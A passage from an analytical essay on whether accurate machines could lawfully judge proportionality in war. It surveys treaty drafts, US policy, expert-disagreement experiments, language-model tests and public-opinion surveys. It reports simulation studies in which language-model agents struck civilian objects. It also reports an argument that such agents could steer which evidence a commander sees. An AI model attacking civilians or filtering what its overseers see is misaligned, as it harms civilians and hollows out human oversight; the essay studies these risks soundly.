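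The clause weakens any argument that whatever the treaties do not forbid is allowed, so Jensen cannot rely only on the silence of Article 57. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself. If it can, an accurate machine might still be unlawful because killing by machine offends the public conscience. Legality would then depend partly on what the public thinks, including whether people would still object if the machine saved lives.

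### The draft rules in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In December 2025, their Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) had a provisional text, the *Rolling text* (2025). Under this text, the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". For Article 57, that settles who has the duty, but not whether that person may leave the assessment to a machine.

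The main provision on judgement reads: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, including proportionality. The provision justifies human judgement as a means of compliance. If a machine complied just as well without a person weighing each case, a state could argue that the context no longer required a person to do so.

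The next paragraph goes further and recommends that states ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of the machine selecting and engaging targets. This comes closest to imposing the juror's kind of duty, and it contains no exception for accurate machines. But it uses "should" instead of "must", and it does not specify when the human makes the assessment. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair had asked delegates whether people could exercise judgement indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, an officer who approved a "price tag" of acceptable deaths per tank might satisfy the recommendation.

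Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair moved the draft's main provision, on human judgement and control, out of the part on existing law and into the part on obligations specific to these weapons. This fits Jensen's view that existing law contains no agreed requirement of this kind. Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft made human control a positive duty without making clear that weapons lacking it were prohibited. It also regretted the loss of an earlier line calling for the weapons' effects to be predictable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for them.

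The group adopted its final report in early September 2026, after changes in the last week. By then the phrase had become "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Another United Nations transcript shows that, just before the adoption, Türkiye said the phrase set no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct human control. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, also said that accepting the text did not mean accepting it as customary law.

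In the same session the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition of an autonomous weapon distinguishes a particular enemy formation that the planners have identified themselves from a category of targets within which the system picks. A weapon that picks within a category still counts as autonomous. This resembles the difference between a commander who sets a limit for one command post and officers who set a limit for a typical tank.

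The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to the text, but their reactions show that it settled little. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting a week later, where Austria called the result well below its expectations and insisted that humans must always remain in control. Russia also described human control as important for complying with the law, but it wanted each state to choose the form of that control and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

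### United States policy

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but it accepts a proportionality rule. Its main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the department's summary, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

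This rule governs a weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it by allowing an officer to exercise judgement, even if the officer never does. Lieblich and Benvenisti read the 2012 version as a de facto moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, although they noted that senior officials could approve exceptions. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

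A further update was pending in July 2026 (Tan, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026), and no revised directive appears to have come out by early December. Congress may act separately. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). This would move the requirement from the design of the weapon to the conduct of the people using it. The draft does not set a level of judgment, but it would require systems to record how they select targets and let operators intervene.

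The same draft forbids the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, with no exception for a machine that decides well. The ban's supporters may think that no amount of testing could justify the risk, so the ban does not prove that they value human judgement for its own sake. But it shows that legislators can reserve a decision to people when they want to. The committee did not do so for proportionality verdicts, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

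The administration has been pushing in the same direction. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that in June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster. An earlier Pentagon strategy, from January, calls for AI agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) quotes that strategy and argues that agents built on large language models can make the requirement of human judgement meaningless even when a person makes the final decision. A commander might tell such an agent in plain words to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent decides which sensors to use, which conflicting reports to trust and when it has enough evidence. An agent could similarly decide which reports about the command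 post's importance the commander sees, so the commander would still weigh the case, but only as the agent had presented it.

Davidovic concludes that some of these agents are incompatible with the human judgement and control that the Geneva draft asks for. That seems right if the draft asks for judgement as such, but the draft leaves this open. If it asks for judgement only to ensure compliance, a defender of these agents could reply that an agent which reliably selects the right evidence helps the commander comply.

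### Which positions an accurate machine would undermine

In a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, gave the clearest official statement that human control is only a means. Ney saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system" and argued that human control can be useful for applying the law but should not be an end in itself. Someone who accepts this should want an officer to judge each strike as long as officers improve the verdicts, but no longer has that reason if the machine does as well alone.

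The table sorts the main positions by the reasons their supporters have given. A government may have other reasons that it has not stated.

| Position | Stated reason for involving a human | If the machine is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Ney, 2019) | A useful means of applying the law | The reason disappears |
| Russia (2026) | Helps to ensure compliance, in a form each state chooses | The reason largely disappears |
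| Geneva draft, main provision | Needed to ensure compliance | The reason weakens, but the words remain |
| Geneva draft, legal assessment "by a human" | None stated beyond the main provision | The recommendation still applies |
| ICRC | The law requires combatants to judge, and ethics requires human agency | Survives |
| Lieblich and Benvenisti | Power over individuals requires discretion | Survives |

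The United Kingdom's position is harder to classify. In 2019 it suggested that the real issue might be whether people believed machines could meet existing legal and ethical standards, which is a doubt about performance. The Cove reports that its more recent policy calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". That could express a commitment to human judgement for its own sake, or just caution about the machines now available. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility", wording that explicitly requires the responsibility to be human but not the judgement.

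States that doubt machines' accuracy and states that would object even to a perfectly accurate machine can both accept words such as "context-appropriate". As long as machines make serious mistakes, the two groups will often want the same safeguards. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that states think an accurate machine verdict would lack something.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

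At the Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, states had to decide what to do with the expert group's work. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the last night from a treaty supporter's point of view. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text contained only an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

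JURIST reports that the expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

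Much of the argument that night was about legal form, so the result is weak evidence of how states value human judgement. Russia can call human control important and still refuse a treaty, and a state could support a treaty only because it distrusts current machines. The 98 states cannot settle the matter by voting because the Convention works by consensus, so a single government can block any clause that would reserve proportionality verdicts to people.

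## Experiments with experts, language models and the public

Some legal arguments for keeping a person in charge would no longer hold if machines judged proportionality as well as people do, so it matters how well people judge it. Researchers have no known correct verdicts to compare people's answers with, but they can check whether experts agree with one another, whether their answers change when the target has more military value, and whether irrelevant details sway them. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested people in all three ways in *Unreliable protection*.

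### How far experts agree

The researchers recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. Each participant read about two wartime attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. People often confuse proportionality with the separate question of whether an attack is necessary, so both descriptions stated that a less deadly attack would not bring the same advantage.

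Participants first said whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian deaths aside. Those who thought it was then had three main options: the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to name. The table covers the people who named a number. The figures come from a fuller account in Hebrew by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*.

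| Group | Headquarters, median limit | Headquarters, middle half of answers | Air base, median limit | Air base, middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| US citizens | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Even within the middle half of the academics' answers, the limits for the headquarters differ by a factor of ten. The officers' median limit for the headquarters was 50, but their average was over 11,000 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

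The researchers looked for a subgroup that agreed. They divided the spread of the middle half of the answers by the median and, as a rule of thumb, treated a result of 1 or less as reasonable agreement. No group of experts met that threshold for either target. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest from it, with 5.43 for the same target. Americans in both expert groups gave higher limits than the others and disagreed more among themselves. Academic discipline and combat experience made no real difference.

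In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Statman says Israeli officers are far less tolerant of civilian casualties than their "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the experiment were American.

Experts did better on the second test. Academics and officers mostly named a number, as someone who understands the rule should, while the citizens split fairly evenly between the three options. On average, individual academics and officers also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, but the citizens did not reliably do so.

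To test for bias, the researchers changed details that should not matter. They asked some participants whether an attack that killed 30 civilians was permissible before asking for their own limit. They also varied the order of the two attacks and whether the attack was in the past or the future. Mentioning the 30 deaths shifted the answers of academics and citizens, and the order affected the academics. They found no such effects among the officers, but a modest effect would be hard to detect in answers this scattered.

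Training may protect people from some biases. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and Sarel (2022) gave administrative judges, law students and other students differently worded versions of legal cases. The wording hardly affected the judges when they did a proportionality analysis, although other psychological effects still influenced them in unrelated decisions. However, the judges were applying a different rule from the one used in war. Courts use their rule to decide whether a law restricts people's rights too much. The judges also had time to decide and faced no enemy. Even if judges all resist misleading wording, they can still disagree with one another, which was the main problem among the experts on war.

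### What the disagreement means for accuracy

Statman and colleagues measured limits on civilian deaths, and people with very different limits can agree about many strikes. If a strike on the headquarters would kill ten civilians, at least three quarters of the academics and officers who named a number would allow it. If it would kill 1,000, at least three quarters of each group would forbid it. At 100 deaths, at least half of the academics would allow the strike and at least half of the officers would forbid it.

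In a comment published with the 2019 report, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan accept that experts can recognise extreme cases, but say that most attacks fall in between. This may be true, but the experiment did not sample real attacks. It used two targets, both of obvious military value, and it cannot show how many officers would accept 1.9 expected deaths to destroy one command post in a town.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. Each participant judged each target once, so we don't know whether an academic who answered 125 would give the same answer a month later. An army could reduce noise by asking several officers and taking the median, or by using a machine that always gives the same answer to the same case. But if the officers disagree because they have different values, the median only gives an answer in the middle. The gap between Americans and others suggests that some of the disagreement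 comes from different values.

Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who replied to the report, blames the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral views about killing bystanders, and different estimates of how much advantage each attack would bring. A machine might supply better information, which could bring the estimates closer together but would do little about the vague rule or the moral conflict.

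Suppose two armies train machines on expert opinion. One machine ends up with a limit of 50 civilian deaths for a headquarters like this one, and the other with a limit of 500. The middle half of the academics' answers ran from 50 to 500, so both machines might pass a test of agreement with experts. Each army then considers ten such attacks, each of which would kill 300 civilians. The first machine rejects all ten, while the second approves them all and 3,000 civilians die.

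Accuracy therefore has a fairly firm meaning in clear cases, where a machine that disagreed with nearly every expert would probably be wrong. In cases between the extremes, a verdict can be accurate only in the sense that it falls within the range of expert opinion, and the experiment suggests that this range is wide enough to contain most of what the people near the target care about.

This result is a problem for both sides of the debate. The experts give no single answer in middling cases, so defenders of machines cannot say that the machine has found the right one. Defenders of human judgement have to accept that, under human review, the fate of the people in the town may depend on which officer is on duty and which army trained that officer. A fixed limit would at least treat similar towns alike, but the army could also give its officers a fixed limit, so this is an argument for consistency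 more than for machines.

Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who replied to the report, thinks it is wrong about how the rule protects civilians. On the view he describes, the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. The attacker must gather intelligence, plan to reduce the harm, warn civilians where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the attack's effects on them, and investigate afterwards. Cohen says that in the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had taken no precautions. If the rule is mainly meant to require care, investigators could check whether an attacker complied without agreeing on a number. Machines could do much of the work these precautions involve, but an attacker who has taken all of them must still decide whether the remaining deaths are acceptable.

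Some of the researchers argue in *In Bello Proportionality* (de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. They suggest viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person instead of from rules or consequences.

How this affects machines depends on the role good character plays. A proportionate attack might be one that a conscientious commander would approve. A machine could then be accurate by approving the same attacks, whatever its own character or lack of one. Alternatively, a decision might be good because a conscientious person actually made it. A machine could not meet that standard even if its answers matched that person's, so proportionality would require human judgement. That would directly answer the question in the title. The drawback is that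 two conscientious commanders could set limits of 50 and 500, and the people near the headquarters would have no complaint against either.

### Language models on tests and in simulated wars

Researchers have tested what language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, know about the law of war and how they behave in simulations. Neither kind of test quite measures how they weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage.

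In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 519 multiple-choice questions from American military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics, and gave them to 21 models without examples or coaching. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with average scores of 95.4%, and Mistral 7B did worst among the listed models, with 81.1%. Each sample question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. Refusals were rare, and no model declined more than nine questions.

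One of the sample questions describes a target of "significant" military value whose destruction will probably kill 15 civilians, and asks for the main legal constraint on the attack. The correct option is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The two wrong options are that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful and that the law does not protect civilians at all. The question tests knowledge of the rule, which most of the citizens in Statman's experiment may have lacked. A model can therefore answer correctly without judging whether 15 deaths are too many.

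Johns and colleagues report that the models did worse on questions that required weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty than on questions about identifying facts. They warn that a high score is not evidence that a model is ready to act alone. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions, and people then checked them. Models from the same families also took the test, so each faced some questions written by its own family. This method may be good enough for testing recall, but it would be a poor way to write hard cases.

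*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) acted in 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models acted as agents and chose their actions over many turns. The study measured how often they attacked civilian and dual-use targets, and how many simulated civilian casualties they would accept.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, with an average casualty value of 28.4. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes, with an average casualty value of 17.6. Across the study, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in one.

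Attacking a civilian object breaks the rule of distinction, so those strikes were wrong whatever the military gain. The casualty figures are harder to interpret. A model that accepts more deaths late in a crisis may be losing its restraint, or it may be responding to higher stakes, as Statman's experts did when they accepted more deaths for the headquarters. Telling these apart would require comparing each strike's harm with its expected advantage, but the casualty measures cover only the harm.

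Drinkall does not claim to score the models against correct answers or to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. Developers have also released much more capable models since then, so the scores are weak evidence about what an army could buy in late 2026. The differences between the models may stay relevant for longer. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. An official who picked one of these models for its speed or price would therefore also be choosing a level of risk, without having assessed any particular strike.

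A closer test of weighing would present Statman's two attacks to language models many times, varying the target's value and adding the irrelevant mention of 30 deaths to some versions. Researchers could then compare the models directly with the officers. But good results would not establish accuracy. If a program always answered "one death" for an air base and "two deaths" for a headquarters, its copies would all agree, its answer would rise with the target's value, and irrelevant numbers would not affect it. It would beat every officer on all three criteria and still be unfit to judge a strike. Statman and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because experts can agree on a mistake.

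### Choosing between a pilot and a program

Experiments on public opinion can hold the risk to civilians constant and change only who decides, much as the command-post case does. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did this in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a June 2022 survey of 999 Americans. Participants read about a United Nations-backed force in Nigeria that suspects insurgents are training in a village. The commander can send a drone whose human pilot decides what to hit, or one whose computer program decides. Participants had to say which they preferred.

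One group received no information about risk. Other groups learned that the program was as likely as the pilot to mistake civilians for insurgents, somewhat less likely, or much less likely. In the first group, 7% preferred the program. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios, which can be used to estimate the rest of the table.

| What participants learned about the risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Preferred the program |
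|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Same for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the program | About 61% |
| Much lower for the program | About 66% |

The second row is closest to the case in the title, and about 87% of that group still wanted the pilot. Participants had to choose one drone, so someone who slightly preferred a human counted the same as someone who thought the program monstrous. The third row is better evidence of how strong the preference was. A modest safety advantage won over roughly half of the participants, so for them human judgement seems to work like a weak pro tanto reason.

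The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be chance, and about a third of participants preferred the pilot even when the program was much safer. These participants may object to the program on principle, or they may not have believed the risk figures. In a separate survey, 300 people who received no risk figures estimated the risk of a mistake, on average, at 55% for the program and 37% for the pilot. Someone who starts with that belief may keep it even when a questionnaire gives a different number. But people who thought the two drones about equally risky also tended to prefer the pilot, so suspicion of errors does not seem to be the whole explanation.

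The experiment concerns mistakes about who is a civilian. The program did not have to decide whether destroying the camp was worth a known risk to the villagers, which is the part of a proportionality verdict that people might be least willing to leave to a machine. The existing results may not apply to that decision, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with it.

The finding seems to hold outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran a similar preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Support was higher in China than elsewhere. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which is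 evidence against the worry that Americans accepted the program only because its targets were terrorists.

People do not always put lives first when they choose between weapons. *Too Brutal for War* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) found that people often supported operations with weapons they favoured over more effective or less lethal operations with weapons they disliked. It links this to intuitions about which weapons are brutal, indiscriminate or illegitimate. The readiness to switch to a safer drone may therefore be specific to drones, or to how the question presented the risk, and may not reflect what people value in general.

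### Responsibility and dignity in people's answers

Philosophers who object even to an accurate machine usually appeal to responsibility or dignity. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested whether either concern explains what ordinary people prefer.

One group learned that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. It was no more willing to choose the program than the group that learned only that the risks were equal. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. But people who expected these problems were no less likely than others to choose the drone.

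This is some evidence against the idea that people mainly want someone to blame. It is weaker evidence about answerability, because the researchers did not offer anyone who could explain why a lawful strike was worth the risk.

A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the same participants about dignity. Those who were more concerned about it were less likely to prefer the program, although a modest safety advantage seemed to outweigh this concern. One of the three questions about dignity was whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Anyone who agrees with that will prefer the pilot, so part of the correlation may come from asking for nearly the same opinion twice.

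When the researchers asked the 1,037 people directly, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the program and being killed by the pilot, but 41% thought being killed by the program was less ethical. In the main experiment, some participants explained their choice by saying that computers lack compassion, or that killing "needs to be done by human hands". Others expected a person to be better at telling civilians from insurgents. A substantial minority therefore feel that something is wrong with the machine's decision, but most people do not describe it in the terms the dignity objection uses.

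This does not refute the dignity objection. People can recognise a wrong without having the right theory of it, and a philosopher could say that "human hands" is the same thought in plainer words. But supporters of the objection cannot cite public unease as agreement with their account, because most people surveyed rejected it.

### Broader surveys

General polls find more opposition to autonomous weapons than support. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite an earlier survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which about 55% of Americans opposed such weapons, and an international Ipsos poll, in which about 61% of respondents did. Two thirds of the opponents in the Ipsos poll thought that the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53% worried about accountability and 42% worried about malfunctions. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports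 a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, in which 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons and 49% supported research but not deployment.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system received the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Support was higher when AI only identified possible targets for air strikes or suggested options for an attack.

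Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition, with statements such as that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. People who agreed were less likely to accept the autonomous defence system, but their views on the six uses as a whole were almost the same as everyone else's. Beliefs about how much AI benefits society were a much stronger predictor of people's answers, about four times as strong for the autonomous system alone. People's opinions of autonomous weapons may depend a good deal on whether they like AI at home and at work.

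People who object to a machine that kills without human intervention may accept a decision-support system that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer never weighs the case. The survey questions mention a human's presence or absence, and respondents would naturally assume that a human who is present is thinking about the decision. None of the surveys described an officer who glances at the machine's verdict and confirms it, so they cannot show whether the public wants a human to judge the case or only to be present.

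Researchers disagree about what such surveys can measure. Michael Horowitz, who later presented the Pentagon's revised directive, found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when participants learned that the weapons were more useful militarily. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had tested only conditions that favoured the weapons, such as protecting one's own soldiers. She argued that a fair test would also have mentioned civilian deaths, robots going out of control and a greater likelihood of war.

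In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz rejected the charge of bias. He pointed out that someone who opposes autonomous weapons may simply oppose weapons in general, and that many people have no settled opinion or cannot put their moral attitudes into words. Both points seem right. If mentioning one advantage in a questionnaire changes opinions a lot, mentioning one danger would probably change them back, and neither answer is obviously the public's real view.

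Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's attitudes to a weapon depends on moral conviction and on whether they are concerned about the weapon's inherent characteristics or its outcomes. On this account, better machines would win over people who worry about mistakes but do little to persuade people who think a machine should not decide at all. The drone experiment roughly fits this account, since many participants switched and a smaller group did not.

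It is also unclear whether the aversion is specific to killing. Researchers in Germany and at Harvard registered an experiment for May 2026, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, in which about 1,500 Americans would consider AI in different roles, including autonomous weapons and AI judges. If people object as much to AI judges as to autonomous weapons, they are probably averse more to handing grave decisions to machines than to machines that kill.

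### Whether public attitudes carry moral weight

If most people would still prefer a human commander's verdict after accepting that the machine was exactly as accurate, this could be evidence that the machine's verdict wrongs someone. Philosophers often rely on such reactions. For example, most of the case against convicting a burglar by tossing a coin is that nearly everyone finds it wrong.

Reactions are better evidence when we can rule out other explanations for them. Some patients prefer doctors of their own ethnicity, but that doesn't show that other doctors wrong them. In the drone experiment, distrust of the technology is an obvious alternative explanation, and telling people that the risks are equal only partly removes it. Another is unfamiliarity, since people may dislike machine verdicts less as they get used to them, or more after a scandal. A reaction that lasted among people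 who knew the machines well would be stronger evidence than a first impression from an online survey.

It also matters who the participants were. Most were advising a commander on whom to bomb while living in a country where the bombs would not fall. Jungherr and colleagues included Finland and Taiwan, which have threatening neighbours, but left out countries in active conflict, such as Ukraine. The best people to ask about what an army owes the people in the town would be those who have lived near military targets. They might care more than Americans do about having a human decide, or they might find the question absurd and want to know only which drone makes fewer mistakes.

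Attitudes could give an army a reason to act even if they are not evidence of a wrong that exists apart from them. Robert Sparrow argues that what counts as respectful depends partly on shared understandings. If people widely regard killing by machine as an insult, an army that uses the machine insults them, much as it would by mistreating their dead.

Sparrow's argument has some force. An army that could just as easily bury enemy soldiers facing east or west should follow the custom of the soldiers' families, even if it does not share their beliefs. But it should not leave a wounded person untreated to dig the grave correctly. Customs of respect usually give way when lives are at stake, and most participants in the drone experiment seem to have treated their preference for a pilot the same way. Sparrow's argument also depends on the revulsion being widespread. A majority opposed autonomous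 weapons in some polls, but people can oppose them without feeling revulsion, and 71% of the Americans whom Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked saw no special indignity in being killed by the program.

Public attitudes matter in a different way when the question is whether people regard a decision as legitimate. A government that fights in its citizens' name has a reason to fight in a way they accept, even if their objection rests on a mistake. It might do better to correct the mistake first, though, and the reason would disappear if the citizens changed their minds.

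The attitudes of the people in the town can affect the outcome of the war. Kremnitzer suggests that a state fighting terrorism should, when estimating military advantage, allow for the hatred and desire for revenge that an attack may cause, and for the attack's effect on the state's legitimacy. If survivors resented a machine's verdict more than a commander's, and some joined the enemy as a result, the two strikes on the command post would have different consequences. Even someone who cares only about outcomes should then prefer the commander. That would be a reason to avoid machine verdicts wherever people resent them, whether or not the resentment is justified, but also a reason for an army to keep its use of them secret, which few critics of such machines would welcome.

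The same results could matter legally, because the Martens Clause appeals to "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners can cite the majorities against autonomous weapons, and governments can cite the majority who chose the safer drone. Neither result settles what the public conscience requires of an accurate machine. The experiments suggest that most of the public would accept a machine that is more accurate than people, but that most would rather have a person decide if the machine is only equally accurate. They give little indication of how much people would give up to have a person decide.

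## Human judgement in targeting systems now in use

The commander in the command-post case studies a table of risks and decides alone. In a real headquarters, many people and programs share that work, and perhaps none of them compares the expected deaths with the value of the target. How much an army would lose by leaving its proportionality verdicts to a machine depends partly on how much human judgement goes into them now.

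### From target list to approval

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the six phases of US military targeting. Commanders set objectives, staff develop and rank targets, staff compare weapons, a commander decides and assigns forces, units carry out the attack, and staff assess the results. People consider proportionality in three of these phases. Staff estimate the civilian harm while comparing weapons, the commander weighs it when deciding whether to strike, and whoever carries out the attack must stop if the harm begins to look excessive.

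Military staff estimate civilian harm through a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation. They combine the weapon's likely blast with a map of nearby buildings and tables of how many people such buildings usually contain. The tables cannot show that a clinic is unusually full on the day of a strike. The models also often leave out secondary explosions and the later effects of destroyed infrastructure.

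Staff may then compare the estimate with a casualty threshold that commanders set in advance. The US version was the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the largest number of expected civilian deaths that an officer could accept without asking a superior. The reported value for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30, and in some operations it was zero. The threshold determined who had to approve a strike, not how many deaths were lawful. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018.

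Suppose a colonel can approve strikes up to a threshold of five deaths. The average forecast for the command post is 1.9 deaths, so the colonel can approve the strike. If the army applies the threshold to the worst forecast outcome, ten deaths, a general has to decide. The technical choice of which number to compare with the threshold therefore determines how senior the person reviewing the strike is.

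Military lawyers review proposed targets at each level of command, but they usually work from the same file as everyone else. The table shows where software can now contribute and what people still have to weigh.

| Step | What software may supply | What a person may still weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | Detected objects and a ranked list | Whether the target is really military |
| Estimating the harm | Expected deaths for each weapon | Whether the estimate fits this place today |
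| Choosing the weapon | Options ranked by distance, time and fuel | Whether a safer option is worth a delay |
| Comparing harm with advantage | Whether the estimate is below the threshold | What the target is worth and whether that justifies the deaths |
| Approving the strike | A way to order it from the same screen | Whether to strike at all |

Only the fourth step contains the comparison that the proportionality rule requires. An army can employ hundreds of diligent people on the other steps and still have nobody judge proportionality. This happens if the analyst leaves the judgement to the lawyer, the lawyer checks only that the estimate is below the threshold, and the commander checks only that the lawyer has signed.

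### Counting and thresholds

The legal scholar Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that AI decision support may reduce proportionality to a numerical computation. Dorsey treats AI as the next step in a long trend towards quantification in warfare.

The trend goes back at least to the Vietnam War. From 1967 the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Officers supplied subjective or manipulated figures, and the scores poorly reflected what was happening in the villages. The underlying mistake was to treat whatever could not be measured as unimportant. Critics later called this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time.

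In the 1990s, American planners set out to link sensors, commanders and weapons in one network, and speed became a measure of success. After 2001, the United States began "signature strikes" on unidentified people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, and introduced the casualty thresholds and software for estimating civilian deaths (one program was nicknamed "Bugsplat"). Decision-support systems now do more of these calculations, and faster.

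Numbers could displace judgement in two ways. Staff may neglect harms that the software does not measure, such as trauma or the loss of homes and work. They may also come to treat a threshold as an allowance rather than a reason to consult a superior. A colonel with a limit of five civilian deaths may see an estimate of 1.9 and feel that three more would be acceptable, although even one death might be excessive for a minor target.

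The second effect is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The experiment by Statman and colleagues gives it only partial support, because an irrelevant number had no clear effect on the officers. Numbers can also prompt thought. Without an estimate, a commander might never notice the one-in-ten chance of killing ten people, and under a threshold of zero, every strike that endangers civilians goes to someone senior. Dorsey accepts that decision-support tools can sometimes protect civilians, so the worry is that people will stop the discussion too early once they have a number.

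Taylor Kate Woodcock, another legal scholar Dorsey cites, distinguishes systems that recommend a proportionality verdict from systems that supply information for one. Woodcock thinks the first kind is unfit for its purpose because it would compare the case with patterns in its training data, whereas the law requires a commander to judge the case on its own terms and understand the value of the lives at risk. Systems that supply information are less objectionable, but they can still influence the verdict because they select what the commander sees and often cannot explain the selection.

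Woodcock objects to recommendations partly because they would be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, a fault that an accurate machine would not have. Woodcock's other objection is that a statistical prediction differs in kind from legal reasoning, even when the two agree.

A system that supplies information can easily become one that recommends a verdict. Suppose a program only estimates the number of deaths, and its estimate is 1.9. If the army adds a threshold of five and the screen shows green for anything below it, the officer sees something very like a recommended verdict, though nobody set out to build one. A ranked list of targets has a similar effect on judgements of military advantage, since a target at the top looks valuable before anyone has asked why it is there.

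### Israeli systems in Gaza

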